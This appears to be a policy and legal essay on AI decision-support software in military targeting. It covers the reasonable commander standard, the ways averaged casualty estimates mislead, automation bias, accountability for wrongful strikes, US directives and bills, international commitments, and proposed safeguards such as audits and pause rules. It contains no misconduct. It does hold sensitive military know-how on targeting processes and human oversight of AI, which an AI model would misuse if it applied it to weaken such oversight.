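The law judges a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, not by the attack's outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a Danish report from the Centre for Military Studies, traces this principle to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated part of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg held that the destruction was not criminal, given his judgement and what he knew.

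A commander's estimate must be reasonable as well as sincere. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, in 2003, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". An officer can fail this test by ignoring information within reach. At Minab, the target file described a naval base but public business listings showed a school, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonable staff would have checked them.

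The standard gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", according to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, which Dorsey quotes, so two competent officers may disagree about the same attack. But the standard assumes that the officer has weighed the harm against the advantage, and an estimate on a screen can make it look as if someone has already done that weighing.

### A forecast of four deaths

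In a hypothetical case, an armed group stores rockets in a workshop underneath two floors of flats. A colonel may approve a strike on the building if the software predicts no more than five civilian deaths, and a general decides on anything higher. The software simulates the strike thousands of times, and the death toll ranges from 0 to 15, with an average of 4. The colonel's screen shows only the average.

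In 60% of the simulations, the residents are out and nobody dies. In 20%, one family is at home and five people die. In the remaining 20%, everyone is at home and all 15 die. The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 deaths, although no single simulation ends with four deaths.

The number tells the colonel how many civilians would die per strike, on average, if the army carried out many strikes like this one without knowing who was at home. That is useful for comparing weapons, because a smaller bomb might bring the average down to 2. It contributes much less to the other questions the colonel has to answer:

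| Question | What the 4 contributes |
|---|---|
| Are there really rockets in the workshop? | Nothing, because the model assumes that the target is correct |
| Could another weapon or hour spare the residents? | Something, but only if staff run the estimate again for each alternative |
| How many people would the strike injure, and what else would it destroy? | Nothing, because the model counts deaths |
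| How much is destroying the rockets worth? | Nothing |
| Would the harm be excessive? | One side of the comparison, with no scale for making it |

Destroying the rockets could save many lives if the group plans to fire them at a town tonight, but would achieve almost nothing if they have no fuses and the group has hundreds more elsewhere. The screen shows an estimate of 4 civilian deaths in both cases. A second program could score the military advantage at 70 out of 100, but somebody would still have to decide how many points justify a given number of deaths.

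Showing the range would at least give the colonel a reason to ask why it is so wide. The number of deaths depends on who is at home, which staff can find out. Suppose they watch the building for an hour and cancel the strike if they see any residents. If they notice occupied flats nine times out of ten and never mistake empty flats for occupied ones, 64 of 100 planned strikes would go ahead, killing 40 people in total, or about 0.6 per strike instead of 4. If the rockets are only in storage, an hour's wait is probably feasible, so Article 57 would require it before the colonel considered proportionality.

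If the same range came instead from uncertainty about whether the rockets would explode, watching the door would help much less, and the colonel might need to ask for another weapon or wait until the group moved the rockets. So an estimate of "0 to 15" is most useful with a brief explanation of where the uncertainty comes from.

The range also depends on the age of the data. The software counted 15 residents three weeks ago, and eight displaced relatives have since moved in. If they are at home as often as the others and face the same danger, the average rises to about 6.1 and the worst case to 23. The decision now belongs to the general. The original range could not have accounted for the new residents because the software calculated it from the old count, but a date next to the number might have prompted the colonel to check.

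Dorsey notes that collateral damage models often omit secondary explosions and the later effects of an attack. The workshop in this example also contains the pump that supplies the street's water. If the screen read "not included: exploding rockets, loss of water", the colonel would know what to ask an engineer.

All of this assumes that the rockets are there. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to using a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough" to strike. Here, a 70% chance that the workshop holds rockets might justify an immediate strike if the crew seemed about to fire, but otherwise only another day of surveillance.

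A fuller display can still mislead. A colonel who wants to strike can point to the 0 at the low end of the range, and a colonel who has seen hundreds of wide ranges may stop reading them.

### Can an estimate replace legal reasoning?

Woodcock, the lawyer who later co-wrote the paper on Lavender, argued in 2023 that decision-support systems can displace the reasoning the law requires. She distinguishes software that recommends a judgment on whether an attack is proportionate from software that supplies information for that judgment. The colonel's software only supplies information, but it would count as recommending a judgment if the screen also displayed "83% likely to be proportionate".

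Woodcock thinks software that makes recommendations is unsuited to judging proportionality. Proportionality is a standard that calls for discretion in each case, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which a machine can apply because a car is either above the limit or below it. A learning system matches a new attack to its training data, so it does not assess the attack on its own terms. It also has no common unit for lives and military advantage. In Woodcock's view, weighing them means valuing human life, which people can do because they are mortal.

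The point about training data is weaker than it seems, because commanders also learn from earlier cases. Dorsey recommends training commanders by comparison with past attacks. But a commander can explain why this building differs from the last one, while a model can account for the difference only if it appears in the data.

A harder objection is that a recommending system might reduce civilian deaths. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, where AWS means autonomous weapons systems, Bo (2025) quotes Woodcock's answer that such comparisons wrongly equate "the output of algorithms with human judgment". Woodcock adds that the law regulates how commanders decide as well as what results. This fits the reasonable commander standard, which applies to the decision rather than the death toll. But the law regulates these decisions to protect civilians,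 and the families above the workshop would have good reason to prefer whichever method killed fewer people. Some lawyers also read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without specifying that a human must perform it, and on that reading a machine might one day do it as well as a human.

Woodcock is more cautious about software that only supplies information. The danger is that someone has to decide which information is relevant. If developers have trained a system to classify armed men of a certain age as fighters, it will leave some civilians out of its count. The colonel's estimate could then be 4 because the software has labelled two brothers in the flats as militants, and the screen would not show this. Woodcock wants commanders to have at least a basic understanding of how a system works, an explanation for each output, and a justification for how they used it.

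Her argument against recommendations is strong as an account of what current law requires. In her argument about information, she identifies real risks but doesn't show how often they change a decision. To find out, researchers could give military lawyers and commanders the same cases with a single estimate, with a full range, and with no estimate, and compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

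### Speed, deference and a shifting standard

Dorsey and Bo worry more about the conditions under which commanders use these systems. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, argue that speed threatens the duty of precaution whether or not AI is involved. Armed forces want to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than their enemy. Critics whom Bo and Dorsey cite reply that this model suits air combat but transfers badly to cities. A colonel with one target that morning can watch the flats for an hour without delaying anything else, but if the software proposes another target every ten minutes, the same hour means putting off six others.

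Speed also encourages deference. Bo and Dorsey quote the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who writes that the pace and volume of proposals create a climate in which recommendations "are not to be ignored". An officer who rejects a correct proposal may have to explain a later rocket attack, while one who approves a wrong proposal can blame the system. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) extend the argument to systems used earlier in the process, to help identify, select and nominate targets. They argue that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

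*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) focuses on the effect of the number itself. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A colonel who has seen the estimate of 4 and then learns about the displaced relatives may adjust it to 5 or 6 without asking who else has moved in. The limits above which a strike needs a more senior approver can also act as anchors. The US military had dropped such numerical limits from its doctrine by 2018. The limits were never meant to define what is lawful, but an officer with a limit of five can easily treat four deaths as acceptable and stop looking for ways to avoid them. The allowances reported in Gaza would be an extreme case.

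Commanders may also lose the skill of making the judgement. Dorsey cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. The study is suggestive, but a loss of skill would be harder to notice in commanders, because a doctor eventually learns whether a patient had cancer, while a commander may never learn whether a strike was disproportionate.

These effects could also change the legal standard. Woodcock points out that training, experience and military culture shape what commanders regard as reasonable, and Bo cites Klonowska's observation that software design affects it too. Suppose every colonel trains on the same system and approves whatever scores five or below. A tribunal might then conclude that a competent colonel would have followed the system, so each officer's deference would help to excuse deference by others.

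The reasonable commander test still applies to algorithmic targeting, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. This is right as a matter of law, because the test has an objective side and a tribunal could find a habit unreasonable even if every commander shared it. But Bo notes that criminal cases about how armies conduct attacks are rare. In practice, an officer's peers and superiors usually apply the standard, and they trained on the same software. Roff (2022) therefore wants training broad enough for officers to judge whether a colleague used an AI system reasonably, including in which environments and at what risk. Without such training, Roff argues, the doctrine that holds commanders responsible for violations will not work.

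### When ignoring the estimate would be the failure

Supporters of these systems can use the same legal rules to argue for them. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report the claim that AI will make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. Dorsey accepts that it can sometimes help protect civilians. Some supporters go further. Dorsey cites a 2023 paper by H. W. Meerveld and colleagues titled *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

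Software could help the colonel find evidence that families have moved into the flats. That evidence may be in an aid agency's report or a local news article that staff working by hand would never reach in time. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that optional AI in the company's Target Workbench can search such sources for civilians at risk. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the tool is meant to address a real weakness of human staffs.

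*AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical case in which the software helps. A target is about to move, and the only weapon within reach has a larger blast radius than the one first planned. The software flags this and recalculates the expected harm. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes, using the estimate as one input.

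The law arguably requires a commander to make reasonable use of available information. If software with a good record predicts 15 deaths and the colonel strikes without asking why the number is so high, it would be hard to say that the colonel took every feasible precaution. This argument is more convincing for systems a headquarters already has than for those it could buy, because what is feasible depends on the commander's actual circumstances.

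A high estimate of civilian harm gives the commander a reason to stop and look, and if it is wrong, the usual result is a delay or a missed target. A low estimate does not remove the duty to look, since it may be low only because the data are old. A commander who double-checks a low estimate when there is time has not ignored the system in any sense that the law should punish.

The weight an estimate deserves depends on the system's past accuracy. The Centre for Military Studies concludes that commanders must disregard a system that keeps producing errors, even if their superiors have ordered its use, and must stop using it once they have reasonable doubts about its reliability. To have such doubts, they need to know the results of earlier strikes. Dorsey wants armed forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after each attack. If the software predicted 100 deaths over 50 strikes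 and investigators found 250, the colonel should treat its estimate of 4 deaths as closer to 10, or stop relying on it. If the force doesn't investigate its strikes, the colonel has little basis for trusting or distrusting the estimate.

The Danish report also predicts that better technology will raise expectations of certainty. As a result, some commanders could become so cautious that their staffs repeat checks unnecessarily, while others could trust the technology enough to skip checks.

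### Who answers for a wrong number?

Suppose the colonel approves the strike based on the estimate of 4, but everyone is at home and 23 people die. According to the Centre for Military Studies, officers cannot escape responsibility by saying that an AI system recommended the attack, because people still authorised it. But a court would not necessarily convict anyone.

War crimes of this type generally require intent. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, notes that a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a crime. Heller argues that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. Bo accepts that the gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike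 can blame someone else. For example, an analyst may feel pressed for a low estimate and the commander may trust the analyst, and both can call the result a mistake.

The colonel's responsibility depends on what the colonel could have known and done. If a sergeant had reported new families in the flats and the colonel ignored the report, the colonel is seriously to blame. If nobody reported them, and the procedure gave the colonel three minutes and a single number, the mistake may be what Bo, following Jonathan Kwik, calls a forced error, one that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. Bo warns that courts may still blame the colonel, much as pilots were still blamed for some air accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

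The officer who designed that procedure had more control over the outcome, with months to think about whether to hide the range, omit the date and set the limit at five. Bo expects criminal law to focus more on such people, punishing failures of supervision as well as direct acts, based on which risks they knew about or could have foreseen. This is still a prediction, since as of 2025 Bo reported no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI targeting systems. Roff would go further back and hold an official criminally liable, instead of the commander, for approving an AI-enabled weapon whose later violations were objectively foreseeable. The same reasoning could cover an official who buys a harm estimator after tests show that it undercounts people in crowded homes, though letting the commander off entirely would weaken the commander's incentive to question its output.

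Developers are harder to hold responsible. They may have done their work years before the strike, other people have since chosen the data and settings, and with an opaque model nobody may be able to prove what caused the wrong output. Their moral responsibility depends largely on what they told the buyer. A company that knew its average casualty estimate concealed a one-in-five chance of 15 deaths and said nothing bears a good deal of it. If the company explained the range and the army asked for a single number, most of that responsibility moves to the army.

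The state is the easiest of the four to hold responsible in principle. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where it has violated the rules. Someone still has to show a violation, even though they don't have to find a guilty individual first. If the colonel's mistake was reasonable, the state can argue that there was no violation. Woodcock warns that this could allow a system's known weaknesses to cause the same error repeatedly, with each case accepted as an honest mistake.

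The argument that a strike was unforeseeable should become weaker each time. The first strike based on an outdated count of residents may surprise everyone. Once investigators have reported it, the people who run the system know that the count goes out of date. If they still don't show its date on the screen, they can't reasonably say that they couldn't have foreseen the next such strike. Morally, their share of the blame doesn't have to reduce anyone else's, because the colonel who ignored the sergeant and the officer who hid the range could each have prevented the deaths.

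## Rules and safeguards for human control over decision support

Rules on how armed forces buy, test and use software could prevent some of the deaths that courts and investigators act on afterwards. But governments wrote most of the existing rules for weapons, whereas AI decision-support systems only advise.

### A directive written for weapons

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define human judgment, and the text sets no minimum time or amount of evidence. A system can also meet this requirement by allowing people to exercise judgment, whether or not they actually do. The brigade officer with six minutes to decide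 about a farm truck was free to refuse any target on the list, so a system like the one the officer used might well pass.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, but it can be hard to tell what counts as one. It covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which may point out possible targets and rank the ones operators have selected, as long as an operator decides what to attack. Target-ranking software inside a missile battery therefore falls under the directive, while the same software on a headquarters screen probably doesn't. The term "weapon system" is defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary, so lawyers could argue about whether it includes a platform such as Maven, which passes approved targets to firing units. Even if Maven counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not need the approval from three senior officials that many new autonomous weapons require.

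Some policy does cover advisory software. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, and the directive repeats them. They call for auditable data sources and for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". An officer could cite the testing principle to object if a system tested in a desert were sent to a farming district, but the principles don't give the officer the power to stop the move.

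The directive may also be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. It also orders a general policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover advisory software even if the directive stays limited to weapons. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the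 3 September deadline.

### What Congress may add

The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to AI that gives advice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee's version of the 2027 defence policy act would require guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The guidelines would cover software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change". He points out that on a human planning staff, people with different expertise check one another. Software that replaces them may take the same factors into account, but nobody can easily see how it reached its answer.

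The Senate committee finished its own version in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes requirements for human supervision, ways to intervene or switch to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Manual control makes sense for a machine that acts by itself, but when a system's output is a list of names, there is no machine action to interrupt. The records would be more useful for advisory software, because the officer using it needs evidence. The bill would also write the directive's vaguest phrase into law by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't spell out what that judgement would look like.

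Both committees want Congress to hear about incidents involving AI. The Senate's repository would include near misses. For advisory software, a near miss could be an analyst noticing a school an hour before a strike. Such reports would show which errors people catch and how late they catch them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* quotes Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, who now thinks the country should not "just rely on an individual policy in the Pentagon". The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 in 90 days supports his view, since it shows how quickly one administration can change a directive. The defence analyst Paul Scharre prefers a general legal framework that leaves the military room to adapt. No new law has passed yet, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization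 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December. A law would also need people to enforce it, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### International promises

Outside the United States, the relevant commitments are broader and weaker. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) compares the wording of three of them. The first comes from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. The second comes from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. The third is a political declaration that the United States launched the same year.

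Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most recent commitment, but it is known only from Bessent's account, and no written statement released after the presidents' talks included it.

| Commitment | Does it reach advisory software? | What it asks of people | Status |
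|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert group's Guiding Principles, 2019 | Not directly, since the group deals with autonomous weapons | Attention to the quality of "human-machine interaction" | Voluntary |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Yes, it covers AI systems generally | "Human oversight" of their use | Voluntary |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, it covers "military AI capabilities" | Senior officials oversee development and deployment | Voluntary |
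| US–China understanding, 2026 | Yes, as Bessent described it | Humans are always involved | No published text |

None of these commitments distinguishes good oversight from bad. The understanding Bessent described would permit an officer to spend only 20 seconds confirming that a target is male, because that officer is involved in the decision.

Bode argues that when states agree on human control without defining it, what they do in practice comes to define it. Her main example is air defence systems, which at least 89 states operate. Since the 1960s, designers have handed over more and more tasks to these systems. Operators may have nothing to do for hours and then have a few seconds to authorise an attack. Governments still call this human control, and over time it has shaped how much control they accept as enough. The same could happen with target lists if armies get used to reviewing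 them very quickly before anyone sets a standard.

Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) examine in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* whether the talks on autonomous weapons should also cover advisory software. They find that both kinds of system change the human role and share many technical weaknesses, but cause harm by different routes. A false identification by an autonomous weapon, which operates only during an attack, can lead straight to a strike. Advisory software operates across several stages of targeting, and its mistakes cause harm only if people act on them. The main legal worry about autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control their effects, while a user of advisory software may become a "passive approver".

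They add that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Bode gives the example of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it without human supervision. Its Turkish manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. But the manufacturer had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, and an inspector can't tell from a label which mode a unit used.

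Blanchard and Bruun give governments three options: add advisory systems to the weapons talks, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice depends on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, draw on lessons about oversight from the weapons talks, and commission research on the gaps. Their advice is cautious, and the comparison supports a stronger conclusion. Whichever forum governments choose, they need rules for the stages at which advice enters the decision. A rule about stopping a weapon in flight would not have corrected the outdated record at Minab, which was already wrong years before the launch.

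### Control from purchase to retirement

Bode proposes following human control across a system's whole life. For the brigade, this would mean asking at purchase whether the system had been tested near farms, and before deployment how many ordinary trucks it flags. During use, the brigade would ask whether officers can open the archive, and afterwards whether anyone recorded that the cargo was hay.

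A NATO research group's report on meaningful human control identifies 17 methods for achieving it, including design guidelines, measures of how well people understand a situation, and organisational training, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. The group combines them in a "bowtie" model, which links individuals and systems to the organisations and societies around them, and concludes that there is no universal solution. The list is useful for planners, but a military could adopt only the easiest few methods and still describe its control as holistic.

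Control across a system's life has to start with the contract. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether the Pentagon's standard process for buying software prepares officials for this. They traced two invented programs, one AI and one conventional, through the planning documents that a purchasing office must produce, and noted where the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. The process handled testing and frequent software releases fairly well, but it gave weak or no direction on training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do when performance declines. Guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents, so each office has to find and interpret it.

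An office could therefore complete its core paperwork without deciding whether a reviewer will see the date of a record. Because the program was imaginary, the study can't show how often this happens, and a good office may read the supplements anyway. Lugo and Davis suggest adding a special track for AI to the existing process and changing the documents themselves. Changing the documents seems particularly worthwhile, because officials under deadline will fill in a required box more reliably than search for advice. The defence act for 2026 takes a related step by requiring a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold.

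### Limits on where and how fast

The last person to approve a strike still matters, but can't make up for everything that happens before that approval. On 16 September 2026, a bipartisan group of House members held a hearing on this problem. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names decision-support systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a serving official or contractor. The hearing was therefore a better guide to the concerns than to what addressing them would require.

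One safeguard is to limit where a unit may use a system. This addresses the failure in the brigade example, where the software first encountered farm trucks during a live operation. Directive 3000.09 already has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, under which a substantial change in the intended environment or targets can require a new senior review. Applying such a rule to decision support would require some weeks of testing before each new campaign. Testers could check whether it worked by comparing error rates in the approved area with those in actual use. The rule would have little practical effect if approvals were as broad as "all land environments".

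Rules can limit the pace of review so that reviewers don't have to rush. In the earlier illustration, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts had 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If a rule required at least 30 minutes per target, they could check 480 a day and would need just over two days to check them all. To finish in one day, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers. Reviewers could also satisfy the rule by leaving a file open while they worked on something else, so time spent is weak evidence of careful review. An increase in the number of errors they found after the change would be better evidence.

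### Old records and hidden doubts

Mandatory re-verification is meant to prevent failures like the one at Minab. It works best when each target record has an expiry date, after which the target comes off the strike list until someone has checked it against new evidence.

The cost of checking sites depends on when staff do the work. If a command keeps 10,000 sites on file and each needs a two-hour check every two years, the checks take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. Six salaries are a small expense compared with cruise missiles, but the analysts have to do the work in peacetime, when nobody is asking for it. If they leave it until the week before a war, officials face the choice they reportedly faced in February 2026.

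An analyst who has only an hour to review 40 expired records may change the dates without checking anything. The rule for renewing a record should therefore require a source newer than the last check, and analysts must enter corrections in the main database as well as the day's list. A supervisor can test the system by having a different team re-examine a small sample. If the second team keeps finding changes that the first team missed, such as new walls or playgrounds, the first team has probably been renewing dates without checking.

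Showing uncertainty and source dates on the screen helps in cases where someone knew about a doubt but the approver couldn't see it. Once built, the display takes little staff time, but every extra figure competes for officers' attention. If every entry reads "moderate confidence, multiple sources", officers will learn to skip the label. Reviewers can test the display by independently checking 100 entries that it marked as 90% certain. About 90 should be right, and if only 75 are, the display is giving officers false confidence. Researchers could also show officers the same cases with and without the dates to see whether the dates lead them to reject more of the bad ones.

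### Second reviewers, logs and audits

A second reviewer helps only if that person can disagree for an independent reason. Take 1,000 nominations of which 50 are wrong, and a first reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, leaving 20. A second reviewer who works separately and is equally good would reduce the 20 to 8. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and the same cropped image, and so catches only one in ten of the remaining errors, 18 are left. Both arrangements put two signatures on the file and nearly double the hours, but the first removes 12 of the 20 errors and the second removes 2. (All these figures are invented.)

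A headquarters could save time by requiring a second review only for recommendations that involve homes, crowded areas or old records. It should record both reviewers' verdicts before they discuss the case. If the reviewers never disagree, either the first is very accurate or the second isn't checking properly. To find out which, the headquarters would need to test them with recommendations that contain known errors.

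Logs can make it easier to learn from a strike afterward, which is difficult because the US military says it can't tell which of its strikes used AI. A useful log would record what the software proposed, what the officer saw and for how long, and why the officer agreed or refused. At 30 seconds an entry, logging 1,000 decisions would take a little over eight hours of staff time.

The design of the log can also change decisions. The brigade's officer had to justify a refusal but not an approval, which makes approval the easier choice when 39 entries are waiting. Requiring a reason for both would remove that pressure. If the reasons came from a drop-down menu, officers would probably select "meets criteria" out of habit. Officers may also stop refusing if superiors use the log to find out who is slowing things down, so a fall in overrides could mean that the software has improved or that officers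 are afraid to refuse. One way to test a log is to ask an outsider to reconstruct an old decision from it.

An audit can tell these apart because it checks whether the decisions were right. Auditors would research random samples of both approved and rejected targets again, using separate sources. If they checked only approved targets, an officer who rejected everything would appear to make no mistakes. If auditors check 30 approved targets and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. They would need to check about 300 without finding a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%. At two hours each, that would take 600 hours of skilled work from people who could otherwise be reviewing current targets.

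Auditors can also plant false entries to see whether reviewers catch them. This is best done in exercises, because a false entry missed in a live queue could lead to a strike. Letting auditors use the same data, or a definition as broad as the one reported for Lavender, is the easiest way to spoil an audit.

### Training, and an officer who can stop the system

Training is the least controversial safeguard, and the White House memorandum orders a new AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. Training addresses both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, and the experiments suggest that practice with a system that sometimes fails would help more than a lecture. One eight-hour day for each of Maven's 100,000 users would take 800,000 working hours, and a short course for everyone would probably do less good than several days for the people who review targets. Commanders would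 learn more about the training's effect by testing how many planted errors trained officers catch six months later than by counting completion certificates.

Training also goes out of date when the software changes, which is one argument for the AI safety officer that Probasco and colleagues want in each unit. This officer could notice that a model performs worse in snow, warn reviewers after an update, and collect error reports. The White House memorandum would make part of this job easier because it calls for safeguards against companies materially altering a system without the government's knowledge and approval, though information about any changes would still have to reach the unit.

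The post would require one scarce expert per unit. The operator qualifications and unit certification that Probasco and colleagues also recommend would require exercises and examiners as well. The post would be worth little if the commander gave it to a junior officer who already had three other duties, or wrote the performance review of the officer who might switch off a tool the commander favoured. An independent reporting line and the authority to suspend a system would help. The arrangement could be judged by how long it takes for a reported fault to reach the developers and for the fix to reach the unit. An officer who has reported no faults in a year is more likely to be ignored or overworked than to have a system without faults.

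### A pause after grave civilian harm

The strongest proposal would no longer leave it to the unit to decide when to stop using a system. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) borrows the idea from software companies that halt new releases once a service has failed too often. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the system in comparable missions and an independent review of the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. The article notes that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent program in March 2026 while it was still investigating Minab. It also cites ICRC advice that militaries re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

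A pause is meant to prevent the same error from happening again. If one old record led to a strike on a school, other records of the same age may be just as wrong, and another mistaken strike could follow the next day. Pausing only strikes on fixed targets with old records would have caused fairly little disruption, because buildings stay where they are and can be struck later. Suspending all of Maven during a war would be more disruptive, because staff would return to moving information between eight or nine systems by hand, which is slow and produces its own mistakes.

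A mandatory pause also gives commanders a reason not to find out about civilian deaths. Someone outside the command would have to decide whether the evidence was credible, but with whole civilian-harm teams gone, it is unclear who could do this. The rule could also fail less visibly if officials defined "comparable missions" so narrowly that no other mission qualified, or closed the review within hours. A published explanation within months and no second strike from the same cause would show that the rule had worked.

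### When slower review costs lives

The military objection to these safeguards is that delay also kills people, because a launcher that survives an extra hour of checking may fire at a town or at friendly soldiers. NOTUS quotes the argument that any discussion of limits has to include what adversaries are doing, because American forces will have to respond. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress should oversee AI planning tools but warned that excessive controls would waste opportunities and that lawmakers might be slow to loosen them as the software improved. The administration has more than one view of limits. Hegseth wants AI without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, while the same article reports that Vice President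 JD Vance urged Air Force cadets not to concede their decisions to AI.

The objection that checking targets can lead to more deaths than it prevents is sometimes right. Suppose staff propose 100 strikes on mobile launchers. Ten are mistakes that would each kill four civilians, and an hour's check would catch half of them, saving 20 people. If five real launchers fire during that hour and each kills two people, the delay leads to ten deaths and the check is worth making. If 20 fire, the delay leads to 40 deaths and the check is not worth making. Delaying a strike on a fuel depot or a barracks usually leads to close to zero deaths, so the objection is much weaker for those targets.

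The speed of a process that includes human review should also be compared with how long the task took before the software was introduced. If software cuts a search from two hours to ten minutes, adding a 30-minute review still saves 80 minutes. Hasty decisions can also cause military losses, as the Patriot crew's attack on the British Tornado showed.

In some cases, such as an artillery duel or a wave of incoming missiles, an enemy who skips the checks still gains a real advantage. Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets. Rules for advisory software could similarly allow a very short review for a launcher about to fire and require the full one for a house or a fixed site. Commanders would be tempted to call everything urgent, so the log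 should record who imposed the deadline and why. Auditors could then question a commander if most of a month's "urgent" targets were buildings.
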